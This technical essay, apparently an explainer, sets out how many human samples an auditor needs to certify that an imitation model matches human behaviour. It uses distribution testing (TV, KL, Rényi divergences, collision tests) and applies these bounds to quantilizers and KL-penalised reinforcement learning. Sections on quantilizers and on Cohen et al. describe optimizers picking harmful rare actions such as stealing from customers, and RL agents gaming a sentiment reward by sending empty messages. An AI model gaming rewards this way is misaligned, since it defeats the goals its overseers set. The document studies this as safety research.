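# How many samples it takes to certify that an imitator matches human behaviour

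## The certification problem and the language of distribution testing

Distribution testing, a field between theoretical computer science and statistics, studies how many independent observations of a random source are needed to decide whether the source follows a given probability distribution or is far from it. Statisticians have worked on such questions since Karl Pearson introduced the χ² test in 1900, mostly for samples that are large compared with the number of possible results. *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) describes the newer field as focused on the opposite case, where the possible results far outnumber the observations and most never appear in the data.

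A developer collects demonstrations from people, such as replies to messages, programs or plans, and trains a model on them. An auditor must then state how closely M, the distribution of the model's outputs, matches H, the true distribution of human behaviour. The auditor can sample M as often as computing resources allow, and can often compute the probability that M gives to a particular output. But the auditor can learn about H only from N samples of human behaviour, each of which takes a person's time to produce. These samples must be fresh, because a model that has memorised its training demonstrations will appear to match H very well if the auditor compares it with those same demonstrations.

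### Outcomes, samples and total variation

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The set of possible outcomes is the outcome space, and n is its size. For language, n grows very fast with the length of the reply. If a reply has 20 tokens (a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model emits at one step) and there are 50 plausible options for each token, then n = 50^20, about 9.5 × 10^33. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, so allowing only 50 is a simplification that makes n smaller. If people's replies were spread fairly evenly over such a space, two people would almost never write the same one.

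For a smaller case, suppose people choose six-digit passcodes, from 000000 to 999999, and M imitates their choices. Here n = 1,000,000.

Samples are independent when they all come from the same distribution and no draw influences another. In a study of human behaviour, a thousand replies from one volunteer are samples of that volunteer and carry little information about the population. In the theorems, N is the number of independent samples, so it can be much smaller than the number of rows in a dataset.

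The usual measure of how far apart two distributions lie is total variation distance, or TV. An event is any set of outcomes, and TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that H and M give to the same event. Consider a request that people answer in one of three ways:

| Response | H | M | M − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| ask a question | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| refuse | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |

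The probability of "comply" differs by 0.10 between H and M. The probability of "ask or refuse" also differs by 0.10, at 0.30 under H and 0.40 under M. No event has a larger gap, so TV is 0.10. A quicker way to compute TV is to add the absolute differences for the individual responses, which gives 0.20, and halve the sum. Halving is needed because the sum counts both the probability M lacks on some responses and the equal excess it has on others.

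Comparing outcomes one at a time is almost enough when there are three, but not when there are a million. Let H be uniform over all one million passcodes and M be uniform over the even ones. Each code's probability differs by only one in a million between H and M, yet the event "the code is even" has probability 0.5 under H and 1 under M, and TV is 0.5.

TV also measures how well an observer can tell from one response in the table whether H or M produced it. The best rule is to answer "M" when the response is more likely under M than under H, which is the case for asking and refusing. This rule errs with probability 0.30 when the response came from H and 0.60 when it came from M. These probabilities sum to 0.90, which is 1 − TV, and *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2023) gives a short proof that no rule achieves a smaller sum. If a fair coin picks the source, an observer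 using this rule is right 55% of the time.

### What a tester has to do

A tester takes samples and a distance ε, and returns "accept" or "reject". In the basic version it must meet two conditions:

- if M = H, it accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if the TV between M and H exceeds ε, it rejects with probability at least 2/3.

Sample complexity is the smallest number of samples with which some tester meets both conditions on every pair of distributions in the class.

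When TV is above zero but no greater than ε, the definition sets no requirement, so any answer is valid, as Canonne notes. If an auditor reports "accepted at ε = 0.1", this means that the procedure would have accepted with probability at most 1/3 had TV been above 0.1. It does not show that M equals H, or that TV is below 0.1 with probability 2/3.

A 1/3 chance of error is far too high for a certificate, but that figure is only a convention, and repeating the test reduces it. The auditor splits the samples into m separate batches, runs the tester on each and takes the majority answer. Each run is right with probability at least 2/3, so the majority is wrong only if the share of right answers falls at least 1/6 below its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, the probability of this is at most e^(−m/18).

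The error falls slowly at first. Three runs bring the worst-case error from 33% down to about 26%, and five bring it to 21%. With more runs it falls exponentially, so 83 runs guarantee an error of at most 1%, and 125 guarantee 0.1%. (The bound is loose, so somewhat fewer would do.) Each run needs new human samples, so 83 runs require 83 times as many as one run. Canonne points out that this method multiplies the number of samples by a factor proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the permitted error, while for some testing problems the optimal factor is proportional only to the square root of that logarithm.

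### Identity, closeness and tolerant testing

The auditor's access to M determines whether the problem is identity testing or closeness testing. In identity testing, the auditor fully knows the reference distribution and has samples from the other, unknown distribution. In closeness testing, the auditor has only samples from each distribution.

If the auditor can read the model's next-token probabilities, they can compute the probability of any 20-token reply under M by multiplying 20 numbers. M can then serve as the known reference, and certifying it is identity testing. Because TV is symmetric, the auditor can test whether the human data could have come from M instead of the reverse. Sample complexity ignores computing time, so a distribution counts as known if any entry in it can be computed, even though nobody could write out all 50^20 of them.

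If the developer offers only an interface that returns text, the auditor is left with closeness testing. This is at least as hard as identity testing because, as Canonne observes, an auditor can use a closeness tester for identity testing by drawing samples from the known reference. Over a wide range of n and ε, closeness testing needs many more samples. How much the loss of access matters also depends on the size of the outcome space. With passcodes, an auditor can query M hundreds of millions of times and tabulate the results. M is then known for practical purposes, and only the human samples are scarce. A distribution over 50^20 replies is too large to tabulate by querying.

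In their basic form, both problems test for exact equality, and no trained model equals H exactly. A basic tester may therefore reject an excellent imitator over a negligible discrepancy. Tolerant testing avoids this by using two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. The tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 when TV is at most ε₁ and reject with probability at least 2/3 when TV is at least ε₂. Either answer is allowed in between. An auditor might choose 0.05 and 0.10. Canonne credits the definition to Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld, who also showed that tolerant testing for all pairs of thresholds takes about as many samples as estimating the distance itself. Tolerant testing works with either kind of access to M. Most people have it in mind when they ask whether an imitator is good enough, and it usually takes many more samples than basic testing.

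### How the field began

The central technique came from a problem about graphs. In *On Testing Expansion in Bounded-Degree Graphs*, Goldreich and Ron (2000) wanted to check whether a large network is an expander (roughly, one with no bottlenecks) without reading all of it. A short random walk on an expander ends at a nearly uniformly random node, so they ran many walks from one starting point and counted how often two of them ended at the same node.

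Such a coincidence is called a collision, and collisions are rarest when the distribution is uniform. A sample of 10,000 passcodes contains about 50 million pairs. If all million codes are equally likely, each pair matches with probability one in a million, so the auditor should see about 50 collisions. If only the even codes occur, the expected number is about 100. It would also double for any other half of the codes, including one that nobody had thought to look for. The auditor can therefore detect the difference from the number of collisions, even though the sample covers at most 1% of the possible codes and contains almost no information about any single code.

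*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2000 conference paper, extends the idea to two unknown distributions. It counts collisions within the sample from each distribution and between the two samples, instead of estimating both distributions and comparing the estimates, which takes a number of samples at least proportional to n. If the distributions are equal, all three collision rates agree. In general, the sum of the two within-sample rates minus twice the between-sample rate equals the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. For the table of three responses, this gives 0.540 + 0.445 − 2 × 0.485 = 0.015, which equals 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05². Most of the paper is about getting from this sum of squares to TV.

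Batu and colleagues credit Goldreich and Ron with the first formal analysis of collision counting and cite Donald Knuth for the older suggestion of using it to test uniformity. According to Canonne, the work by Batu and colleagues was the first to study distribution testing for its own sake. The literature has since grown, and Canonne's 2020 survey covers a wide range of properties and kinds of access. The 2023 text covers fewer problems, with full proofs.

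### What a lower bound means

A lower bound on sample complexity is a claim that every procedure using fewer than a given number of samples errs more than a third of the time on some pair H and M. That pair may depend on the procedure. Canonne notes that almost every lower bound in the field holds even for algorithms with unlimited computation, so more computing power generally cannot make up for too few samples.

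Some pairs are easy to tell apart. Suppose people refuse a request 10% of the time and M never refuses. The chance that 50 human samples include no refusal is 0.9^50, about 0.5%, and a single refusal proves that M differs from H, however large n is. In general, larger differences take fewer samples to detect. Canonne describes a procedure that tests at distance 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on down to the target ε, stopping at the first rejection. It rejects a bad imitator after a few rounds that need few samples, but it must run every round before accepting a good one, because acceptance has to rule out every distance above ε.

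An auditor doesn't know in advance whether a pair of distributions is easy or hard, so a guarantee that holds without assumptions has to cover the hard pairs. Canonne adds that for most testing tasks the worst cases are quite natural and likely to come up in practice. Still, a lower bound applies only to the class of distributions and the kind of access for which it was proved. If an auditor can justify an assumption that excludes the hard pairs, or can query the distributions in some richer way, the problem is different and has its own sample complexity.

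### Quantilizers

How good M has to be depends on how its outputs are used, and one proposed use is especially demanding. Jessica Taylor described it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (AAAI workshop, 2016). An ordinary optimizer picks the action with the highest expected utility, which may be bizarre and harmful if the utility function leaves out something people care about. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the distribution of what people would do, where the fraction is measured by probability rather than by number of actions. If the base distribution is H from the table, q is 0.2, and the utility function ranks refusing above asking and asking above complying, the top fifth contains all the refusals (0.10) and half of the questions (another 0.10). The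 quantilizer therefore refuses half the time and asks half the time. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution (five times in this example), which Carey (2019) states as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The expected value of any cost that is never negative therefore grows by at most the same factor. *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's work, gives the limits as 10 times the base distribution's cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

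Nobody can write H down, so a trained model M has to stand in for it. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes using a language model, sampling it many times and keeping the best output. Carey trained quantilizers on between 380 and 3,835 recorded human plays of simple games and control tasks, and lists lack of access to the base distribution among the errors that could undermine the theoretical guarantee. The factor 1/q then limits harm relative to M. It limits harm relative to human behaviour only if no harmful event is many times more probable under M than under H, which a small TV between them does not ensure.

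## Choosing the distance that the use requires

Whether a small total variation (TV) distance between M and H is enough depends on how M's outputs are used. If a system draws one output from M and acts on it, a TV bound directly limits the extra risk. But if an optimizer first searches M for outputs that score well, the chosen action can be harmful every time, even when the same bound holds.

### Acting on the imitator's outputs

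A TV bound of ε means that M(E) ≤ H(E) + ε for every event E. If people cause some accident in 0.2% of cases and ε is 0.1%, the imitator causes it in at most 0.3% of cases. The auditor does not have to list the possible accidents in advance, because the inequality covers every event.

The extra risk accumulates over many rounds. A standard construction, called a coupling, pairs each draw from M with a draw from H so that the two differ with probability equal to the TV. Over T independent rounds, the chance that some pair differs is at most Tε. When no pair differs, the two sequences are identical, so the probability of any event, even one that depends on the whole sequence, is at most Tε higher under M than under H. For ε = 0.001, a hundred rounds add at most 0.1 to that probability.

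The exact limit is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is 0.63 after a thousand rounds at ε = 0.001. An imitator reaches this limit if, on average, one in a thousand of its draws is a harmful action that people never take. To keep the added risk below 0.01 over a thousand rounds, the auditor needs ε = 0.00001 per round.

A ratio bound, M(E) ≤ c·H(E), suits direct use less well. With c = 2, an accident that people cause once in a million cases can rise to at most two in a million, but one that they cause 30% of the time can rise to 60%. *Differential Privacy* (2014) notes the same weakness in a multiplicative privacy guarantee. Ratios also compound over repeated use. Van Erven and Harremoës show in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) that the logarithm of the worst-case ratio adds up over independent rounds, so the bound after T rounds is c^T. Even c = 1.1 gives a factor of about 13,800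 after a hundred rounds. This worst case applies to harms that depend on the combination of actions, while the expected number of accidents within single rounds still grows by at most a factor of c.

### Letting a quantilizer choose

Now let M be the base distribution of a q-quantilizer, and write Q for the distribution of the quantilizer's outputs. No outcome is more than 1/q times as likely under Q as under M, because the quantilizer keeps outcomes with total probability q and scales them up until they add up to 1. Adding up the outcomes in an event E gives

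Q(E) ≤ M(E)/q.

The auditor wants a statement about human behaviour, so H has to replace M on the right-hand side. The two kinds of certificate give different results:

- under a TV bound, Q(E) ≤ (H(E) + ε)/q;
- under a ratio bound, Q(E) ≤ c·H(E)/q.

The ε in the first line does not shrink when the event is rare among people. Suppose the utility function measures a company's profit this quarter. M assigns probability 1% to a plan that takes money from customers' accounts, which none of the people M imitates would do, and assigns every human plan 99% of its probability under H. The TV between M and H is then 0.01. If the stolen money makes this the most profitable plan, it fills the entire top 1%, so a 0.01-quantilizer chooses it every time, whereas sampling directly from M would produce it in 1% of draws.

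A common approximation, in which the system draws 100 plans from M and keeps the most profitable, behaves a little better. The system steals whenever at least one draw contains the theft, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. In general, taking the best of k draws raises the probability of any event by at most a factor of k, so the bounds above also apply to this method with k in place of 1/q.

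To keep the added risk at or below 0.001 with q = 0.01, the auditor needs ε/0.01 ≤ 0.001, so ε must be at most 10^-5. Stronger selection requires a smaller ε, at most 10^-6 when q = 0.001. If the quantilizer makes a thousand independent decisions and their total added risk must stay within 0.001, ε must be at most 10^-8 even at q = 0.01.

These are worst cases, because the factor 1/q applies in full only if the utility function ranks the bad outcomes near the top. If harm were unrelated to utility, the quantilizer would cause it about as often as M does. But people propose quantilizers because they expect the utility function to leave things out, and an action that exploits such an omission will tend to score well. An auditor therefore has little reason to assume that harm and utility are unrelated.

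The choice of distance also depends on how much harm a single action can do. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the quantilizer's guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. This is true with a TV certificate. If one action can cost as much as C, a TV of ε can add εC/q to the quantilizer's expected cost, so no ε above zero is small enough when C is unlimited. Under a ratio bound, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most c/q times that of human behaviour, however large the cost of a single action, so the objection applies only if the expected cost of human behaviour is infinite.

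A ratio bound does not reduce harm that people already cause. With c = 2 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer may multiply a human failure rate by 200. If the total risk must stay below 0.001, people must cause the harm in no more than five cases in a million. Another comment on the same post argues that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety, and the arithmetic supports this for common human failures. MIRI reports two related weaknesses from Taylor's paper: ordinary quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games. In a repeated game, the factor 1/q compounds as c does. Quantilizing two rounds separately at q = 1/8 can make a harmful pair of actions 64 times as likely, while quantilizing the pair as a single decision can make it at most 8 times as likely.

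### Too much probability and too little

The safety calculation requires only that M not give bad events much more probability than H does. M may give them less. It may also leave out some harmless things that people do, although this makes it less useful. Ratios can distinguish too much probability from too little, but TV cannot, because any probability that M lacks in one place has to appear somewhere else.

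Bounding the ratio M/H for single outcomes also bounds it for events. If M(x) ≤ c·H(x) for every outcome x, adding up the outcomes in an event E gives M(E) ≤ c·H(E). *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) also uses a two-sided version, which bounds H/M as well as M/H and can likewise be defined over outcomes or events. The two-sided version is too strict for a safety certificate, since an imitator that never produces some rare human joke would fail it.

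KL divergence also has a direction. KL(H‖M) is the average of ln(H/M) over outcomes drawn from H, and KL(M‖H) is the average of ln(M/H) over outcomes drawn from M. Both are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The difference is clear when we compare the thieving imitator with its opposite, which omits an action that people take 1% of the time and scales up everything else to compensate.

| Imitator | TV | KL(H‖M) | KL(M‖H) | Largest M/H |
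|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives 1% to an action people never take | 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite | infinite |
| gives 0% to an action people take 1% of the time | 0.01 | infinite | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The second imitator is a good enough base for a quantilizer for this guarantee. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer built on it makes no event more than 101 times as likely as it is among people, compared with 100 times for one built on a perfect imitator.

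Standard training lowers KL(H‖M). A language model learns to predict the next token of human text, and its loss is the average of −ln M(x) over that text. On fresh text this average equals KL(H‖M) plus the entropy of H, which no model can change. The thieving imitator's loss is therefore only 0.01 nats per reply above the minimum. For a 20-token reply that is 0.0005 nats per token, which a developer watching the loss would be unlikely to notice. The loss contains no separate penalty for what the extra 1% consists of, so a model that spreads it over thousands of harmless misspellings has the same loss.

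*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows what this kind of training does control. When b is larger than e, the share of human replies to which a model gives less than 1/b of their true probability is at most KL(H‖M)/(ln b − 1). If KL(H‖M) is 1 nat, for example, at most 17% of human replies can be more than a thousand times rarer under M than under H. The paper also proves that this share determines whether drawing many samples and keeping the best will succeed at a task. A developer needs this result, which concerns H/M, to know whether a search through M will find the good answers that people give, but it gives no limit on M/H.

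In principle, a low training loss could still guarantee a small TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result included in van Erven and Harremoës's overview, gives TV ≤ √(KL/2) with KL in either direction. Guaranteeing the TV of 10^-5 from the quantilizer example this way would require a KL(H‖M) of at most 2 × 10^-10 nats for the whole reply. The auditor also has no general way to measure KL(H‖M). Chen and colleagues note that it depends on the unknown probabilities under H, and that the measurable loss is only an upper bound. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL at the end of training grew in proportion to output length.

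### Optimizers with a KL or TV limit

Quantilizers are one way to keep an optimizer near human behaviour. Developers of language models more often use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn a higher reward, with a penalty on KL(P‖M), the KL divergence of the new system's distribution P from the base model's distribution M. If M gives a bad action zero probability, any P with a finite penalty must do so too. The hope is that if M is already near H, keeping P near M will keep P near H.

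Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this hope can fail. Their Proposition 1 states that, for any ε above zero, KL(P‖M) and KL(H‖M) can both be at most ε while KL(P‖H) is infinite. KL therefore does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is at most the sum of their distances to any third point.

Their proof uses a coin that never lands heads under H but lands heads with probability ε/2 under M (for ε up to 1), and it sets P equal to M. Then KL(P‖M) is zero, and KL(H‖M) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is below ε. But KL(P‖H) is infinite, because P produces heads and H never does. With ε = 0.02, the coin lands heads 1% of the time under M, which reproduces the earlier example of the thieving imitator. This failure requires no optimization, since P is just M. Cohen and colleagues add that a small KL(H‖M)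 is "typically all we can expect" from training M to imitate.

They also explain why a careful imitator would assign probability to actions that people never take. Their theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates. When something happens for the first time, the hypothesis "people now switch to behaviour X" has fitted all earlier data as well as its rivals have, so the imitator cannot rule it out. If X is simple to describe, the hypothesis keeps substantial weight. An optimizer can wait for such an event and then switch to X with only a small increase in KL divergence. The bound on this increase does not depend directly on the amount of training data, although the remaining unprecedented events become more complex as data accumulate. This imitator is not computable, so the theorem does not apply directly to any real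 model.

In an accompanying experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained agents to play a teacher in a text conversation, using Mixtral-8x7B as both the base model and the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, and an empty reply earned a neutral score. With a KL limit of 20 nats per conversation, the agents learned to send empty messages, which led the student to send empty replies. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, while the agent was switching to silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agents managed this switch only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching above the 10-nat agents' in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agents' in 89%.

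Cohen and colleagues think that fewer than one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would contain a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they infer that KL(P‖H) exceeded 10 nats while KL(P‖M) did not. This is a guess about H, because they had no human teaching data, and it rests on only three agents with the 10-nat limit. It is still a plausible example of the gap that Proposition 1 allows.

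A ratio bound closes the gap. KL(P‖H) equals KL(P‖M) plus the average of ln(M/H) over outcomes drawn from P, and if M/H never exceeds c, that average is at most ln c. The two steps then add up as one would hope. (The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose, a "pessimistic" imitator that asks for help when unsure, aims at c = 1.)

Replacing the KL penalty with a TV limit makes matters worse, even when M equals H exactly. Suppose the optimizer may choose any distribution P within a TV distance of 0.01 from M. It gains the most utility by moving 0.01 of probability from the least useful actions to the most useful one, even if no person would ever take that action. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that only optimal actions can become more probable. If some other action had gained probability, moving a little of that gain to an optimal action would raise the expected utility without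 increasing the TV distance, so P could not have been the best choice.

The limit caps the added risk at 0.01 in this example. A developer could set it lower, but the system would then act almost exactly like M, and any remaining improvement would come from the unrestricted optimization that the limit was meant to prevent. A 0.01-quantilizer has a total variation (TV) distance of 0.99 from its base, but it never takes an action to which the base gives zero probability.

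### Between KL and the ratio bound

Rényi divergences form a family that runs from KL to the logarithm of the ratio bound. For an order α above zero and different from 1,

D_α(M‖H) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ M(x)^α · H(x)^(1−α),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence never decreases as α grows. As α approaches 1 it becomes KL(M‖H), the average of the log ratio. At order 2 it is the logarithm of the average ratio, with the average taken over draws from M. At order infinity only the largest ratio counts, and D_∞(M‖H) ≤ ln c is exactly the ratio bound. For the table of three responses to a request (comply, ask, refuse), the values are 0.024 at order 1, 0.050 at order 2 and 0.405 at order infinity. The last is ln 1.5, because M refuses 1.5 times as often as people do.

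For a rare harm the choice of order matters a great deal. When α is above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

M(E) ≤ (e^D · H(E))^((α−1)/α), where D = D_α(M‖H).

At order 1, a weaker limit applies: M(E) ≤ (KL(M‖H) + ln 2)/ln(1/H(E)). *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) uses a limit of this form for mutual information, which is a KL divergence. The next table assumes that people cause the harm once in a million cases and that the divergence is ln 2 at the order the auditor has certified.

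| Certified order | Limit on M(E) | Limit for a 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.10 | none |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.0000074 | 0.00074 |
| infinity (ratio bound, c = 2) | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |

KL divergence is a weak constraint on rare harms, even in the direction that matters for safety. If an event has probability one in a million under H and one in a hundred under M, KL(M‖H) can be as low as 0.08 nats, yet the event can fill the entire top 1% of M from which a 0.01-quantilizer samples. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) observes that bounds of finite order weaken as outcomes become less likely, whereas a bound on the probability ratio allows the same factor for every outcome.

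The same work discusses a popular compromise, which adds a small allowance to the ratio bound: M(E) ≤ c·H(E) + δ. In privacy, this allowance permits a complete breach with probability δ. Under a quantilizer it becomes δ/q, so δ must be as small as the ε in the TV calculation, which is 10^-5 for an added risk of 0.001 at q = 0.01. An auditor who excludes "a few unusual outputs" from a ratio certificate must therefore show that M produces them with probability at most δ.

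A Rényi divergence can also serve as the optimizer's penalty. Suppose an optimizer chooses P to maximise its expected score minus γ·D_α(P‖M), where γ sets the weight of the penalty. At order 1, which is the KL penalty, the best P multiplies each M(x) by e^(score/γ) and rescales. At order infinity, the best P is a quantilizer with base M, whose q depends on γ, the scores and M. Orders in between mix the two behaviours.

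The high orders limit what an optimizer can achieve when M rarely succeeds. Suppose M imitates people solving Sudoku puzzles but almost never reaches a solution. A quantilizer on M will then fail too unless q is tiny. An optimizer with a lower order can succeed, but it may use methods that M almost never produces, and it then loses most of the human resemblance that justified using M as the base.

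A quantilizer's Rényi divergence from its base is the same at every order. Van Erven and Harremoës calculate that restricting a distribution to an event A gives a divergence of −ln of A's probability. When a q-quantilizer's top fraction is exactly such an event, its divergence is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. Many other distributions lie within 4.6 nats of M in KL and raise some event's probability by far more than a factor of 100, so a quantilizer's guarantee does not hold for every optimizer with the same KL. At order infinity, the divergences for the steps from H to M and from M to the quantilizer add up to ln c + ln(1/q), the logarithm of the factor c/q derived earlier.

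In cryptography, Bai, Langlois and colleagues (2015) replace TV with Rényi divergence in *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography*. They find the change particularly suitable when an attacker has to search for a success, such as a forged signature. An optimizer that searches M for a high score is also looking for rare successes, and with a multiplicative bound, successes that are rare under one distribution stay rare under the other.

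The table below lists the requirements, where r is the risk that the auditor will tolerate. This means added risk where the requirement is a TV bound and total risk for the quantilizer with a ratio bound. The table does not show whether any number of human samples can establish a ratio bound.

| Use of M | Distance required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One action drawn from M | TV at most r | No event gains more than ε in probability |
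| T independent actions drawn from M | TV at most r/T per action | The possible differences add up |
| Base of a q-quantilizer, with a TV certificate | TV at most q·r | Selection can multiply the error by 1/q |
| Base of a q-quantilizer, with a ratio certificate | c at most q·r/H(E) for each harm E | Selection multiplies a human rate that is already small |
| Base for an optimizer with a KL penalty | A ratio bound c | KL from H is then at most KL from M plus ln c |
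| Any of these, when the auditor can name the harms in advance | The same limits, on those events only | The risk depends on M(E) and H(E) for the harmful events alone |

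## Testing exact equality in total variation

Theorists know most about how many samples testing takes in total variation (TV). The easiest problem in TV is to distinguish M = H from a TV distance above ε. A tester that meets any stronger requirement in TV also solves this problem, so it needs at least as many samples as this problem requires.

### Counting repeats

Batu and colleagues' collision-based test begins with four steps. Here, a repeat (or collision) is a pair of samples with the same outcome, so an outcome that occurs three times makes three repeats.

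1. Draw N samples from H and N from M, and count the repeats within each set.
2. Draw N more from each, and count the repeats between the two new sets.
3. Add the two within-set counts, subtract the between-set count, and double the result.
4. Reject if the result exceeds a threshold.

Dividing the result of step 3 by N² gives an estimate of the squared ℓ2 distance, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. Suppose H is uniform over the million six-digit passcodes. The table gives average counts for N = 10,000, first when M equals H and then when M produces only even codes, which makes TV 0.5.

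| Average count | M = H | M produces only even codes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats within the human set | 50 | 50 |
| Repeats within M's set | 50 | 100 |
| Repeats between the new sets | 100 | 100 |
| Result of step 3 | 0 | 100 |

When M = H, the result has a standard deviation of about 28. Batu and colleagues set the threshold at 75, three quarters of the value they want to detect. The test then errs less than a third of the time in both cases.

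Detecting a TV of 0.1 takes 25 times as many samples as detecting a TV of 0.5, or 250,000 per set, because the number needed grows as 1/ε². The squared ℓ2 distance can be as small as 4ε²/n, which happens when H and M differ by the same amount on every outcome. The average result of step 3 is then 4ε²N²/n, and its standard deviation is about N√(8/n). N must be of order √n/ε² for the average to exceed the standard deviation.

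This calculation assumes that no passcode is much more common than the others. Suppose instead that people and M both choose 123456 10% of the time. A set of 250,000 samples then contains about 25,000 copies of it, which make 312 million repeats. The number of copies varies by about 150 from one set to the next, which alone shifts the number of repeats by 3.75 million. The difference the auditor is looking for may add only 2,500 to the result.

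Batu and colleagues therefore treat common outcomes separately. They call an outcome common if its probability exceeds (2ε/n)^(2/3), which for passcodes at ε = 0.1 is about 1 in 29,000. (The threshold uses 2ε because their distance measure is twice TV.) Each distribution can have at most about 29,000 common codes. The auditor counts how often each common code occurs in the two samples and rejects if the counts differ too much in total. To test the remaining codes, the auditor draws new samples, replaces every common code with one chosen uniformly at random, and counts repeats as before. The total number of samples needed is proportional to n^(2/3)·log n/ε^(8/3).

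Chan, Diakonikolas, Valiant and Valiant later found a test that needs no separate stage for common outcomes. If an outcome occurs X times in the human sample and Y times in M's sample, it contributes

((X − Y)² − (X + Y))/(X + Y)

to a total, and the auditor rejects when the total is large. As Canonne notes, the formula is a variant of Pearson's χ² test. An outcome that occurs once contributes 0. One that occurs twice in the same sample contributes 1, and one that occurs once in each contributes −1, so for rare outcomes the total again compares repeats within and between samples. The division keeps common outcomes from dominating. Counts of 25,000 and 25,150 for 123456, a difference well within chance, contribute −0.6, while counts of 25,000 and 27,000 contribute 76. This test needs on the order of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) samples, or √n/ε² if that is larger.

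### When the auditor knows M

If an auditor can compute M's probabilities, only the human distribution H is unknown. When M is uniform over the passcodes, the auditor only needs to count repeats in the human sample. With N = 100,000, the expected number of repeats is 5,000 if H = M, with a standard deviation of 71. If TV is 0.1 and H differs from M by the same amount on every code, the expected number is 5,200. A threshold of 5,100 gives the wrong answer about 8% of the time in either case.

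A proof has to cover every possible H, including those with a few very common codes, and allow for much more variation. Canonne proves that 64√n/ε² samples suffice for this test, or 6.4 million here. The rate √n/ε², without the constant 64, gives 100,000.

The same method works when M is not uniform. The auditor splits each outcome into copies, with the number of copies proportional to the outcome's probability under M. The model in the earlier table complies with probability 0.60, asks a question with probability 0.25 and refuses with probability 0.15. "Comply" becomes 12 copies, "ask" 5 and "refuse" 3, which makes M uniform over the 20 copies. The auditor then replaces each human response with a randomly chosen copy of it, which leaves TV the same, and tests for uniformity. Probabilities that don't divide evenly require rounding, but Canonne notes that the conversion loses only a constant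 factor. Identity testing therefore takes at most on the order of √n/ε² samples for any M, and concentrated distributions can take far fewer.

### Why fewer than √n samples cannot work

Paninski's *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* gives the matching lower bound. Let M be uniform, and group the n outcomes into n/2 pairs, so that 000000 goes with 000001, 000002 with 000003, and so on. In each pair, a fair coin flip determines which outcome has probability (1 + 2ε)/n under H, and the other has probability (1 − 2ε)/n. Every outcome's probability differs from 1/n by 2ε/n, so the n differences add up to 2ε, and TV is half that sum, or ε. The auditor may know M and the pairing but not the results of the coin flips.

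One sample from a pair doesn't help the auditor distinguish H from M, because both give the pair a total probability of 2/n and the fair coin makes either member equally likely to turn up. If no pair occurs twice in the data, the human sample looks exactly like a sample from M, so no calculation can tell them apart.

There are about N²/2 ways to choose two of the N samples, and any two fall in the same pair of outcomes with probability 2/n. The auditor should therefore see about N²/n such coincidences, and about half of them, N²/(2n), are exact repeats of one outcome. With 100 passcodes the expected number of coincidences is 0.01, and with 1,000 it is 1. With far fewer than √n samples, the auditor usually has no coincidences to examine.

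Even a coincidence is weak evidence, because both samples are the same code with probability 1/2 under M and 1/2 + 2ε² under H, which is 52% when ε = 0.1. Deciding whether a coin lands heads 50% or 52% of the time takes thousands of flips, and in general the number is of order 1/ε⁴. Setting the number of coincidences, about N²/n, equal to 1/ε⁴ gives N = √n/ε². At N = 100,000 there are 10,000 coincidences, and taking 50% or 52% of them gives the 5,000 or 5,200 repeats found earlier.

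Coincidences are not quite independent flips, so the full proof compares whole datasets. It takes N samples from M on one side and, on the other, N samples from an H whose coins have been flipped at random, and it bounds the TV between the two kinds of dataset. Expanding the squared likelihood ratio and averaging over the coins gives

TV between datasets ≤ ½·√(e^(16N²ε⁴/n) − 1).

No rule can bring the sum of the two error probabilities below 1 − TV, so a tester can keep both at or below 1/3 only if this TV is at least 1/3. Solving for N gives N ≥ 0.15·√n/ε². For passcodes at ε = 0.1, no method can work for every H with fewer than about 15,000 human samples.

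### When the auditor can only sample M

If M is also unknown, people and M can share a set of fairly common outcomes that hide their differences among the rare ones. Batu and colleagues describe such a pair of distributions. With a million passcodes, it looks like this:

- 10,000 heavy codes, each with probability 1 in 20,000 under both H and M, which together make up half of each distribution;
- 250,000 light codes, each with probability 2 in a million under H and zero under M;
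- another 250,000 light codes, each with probability 2 in a million under M and zero under H.

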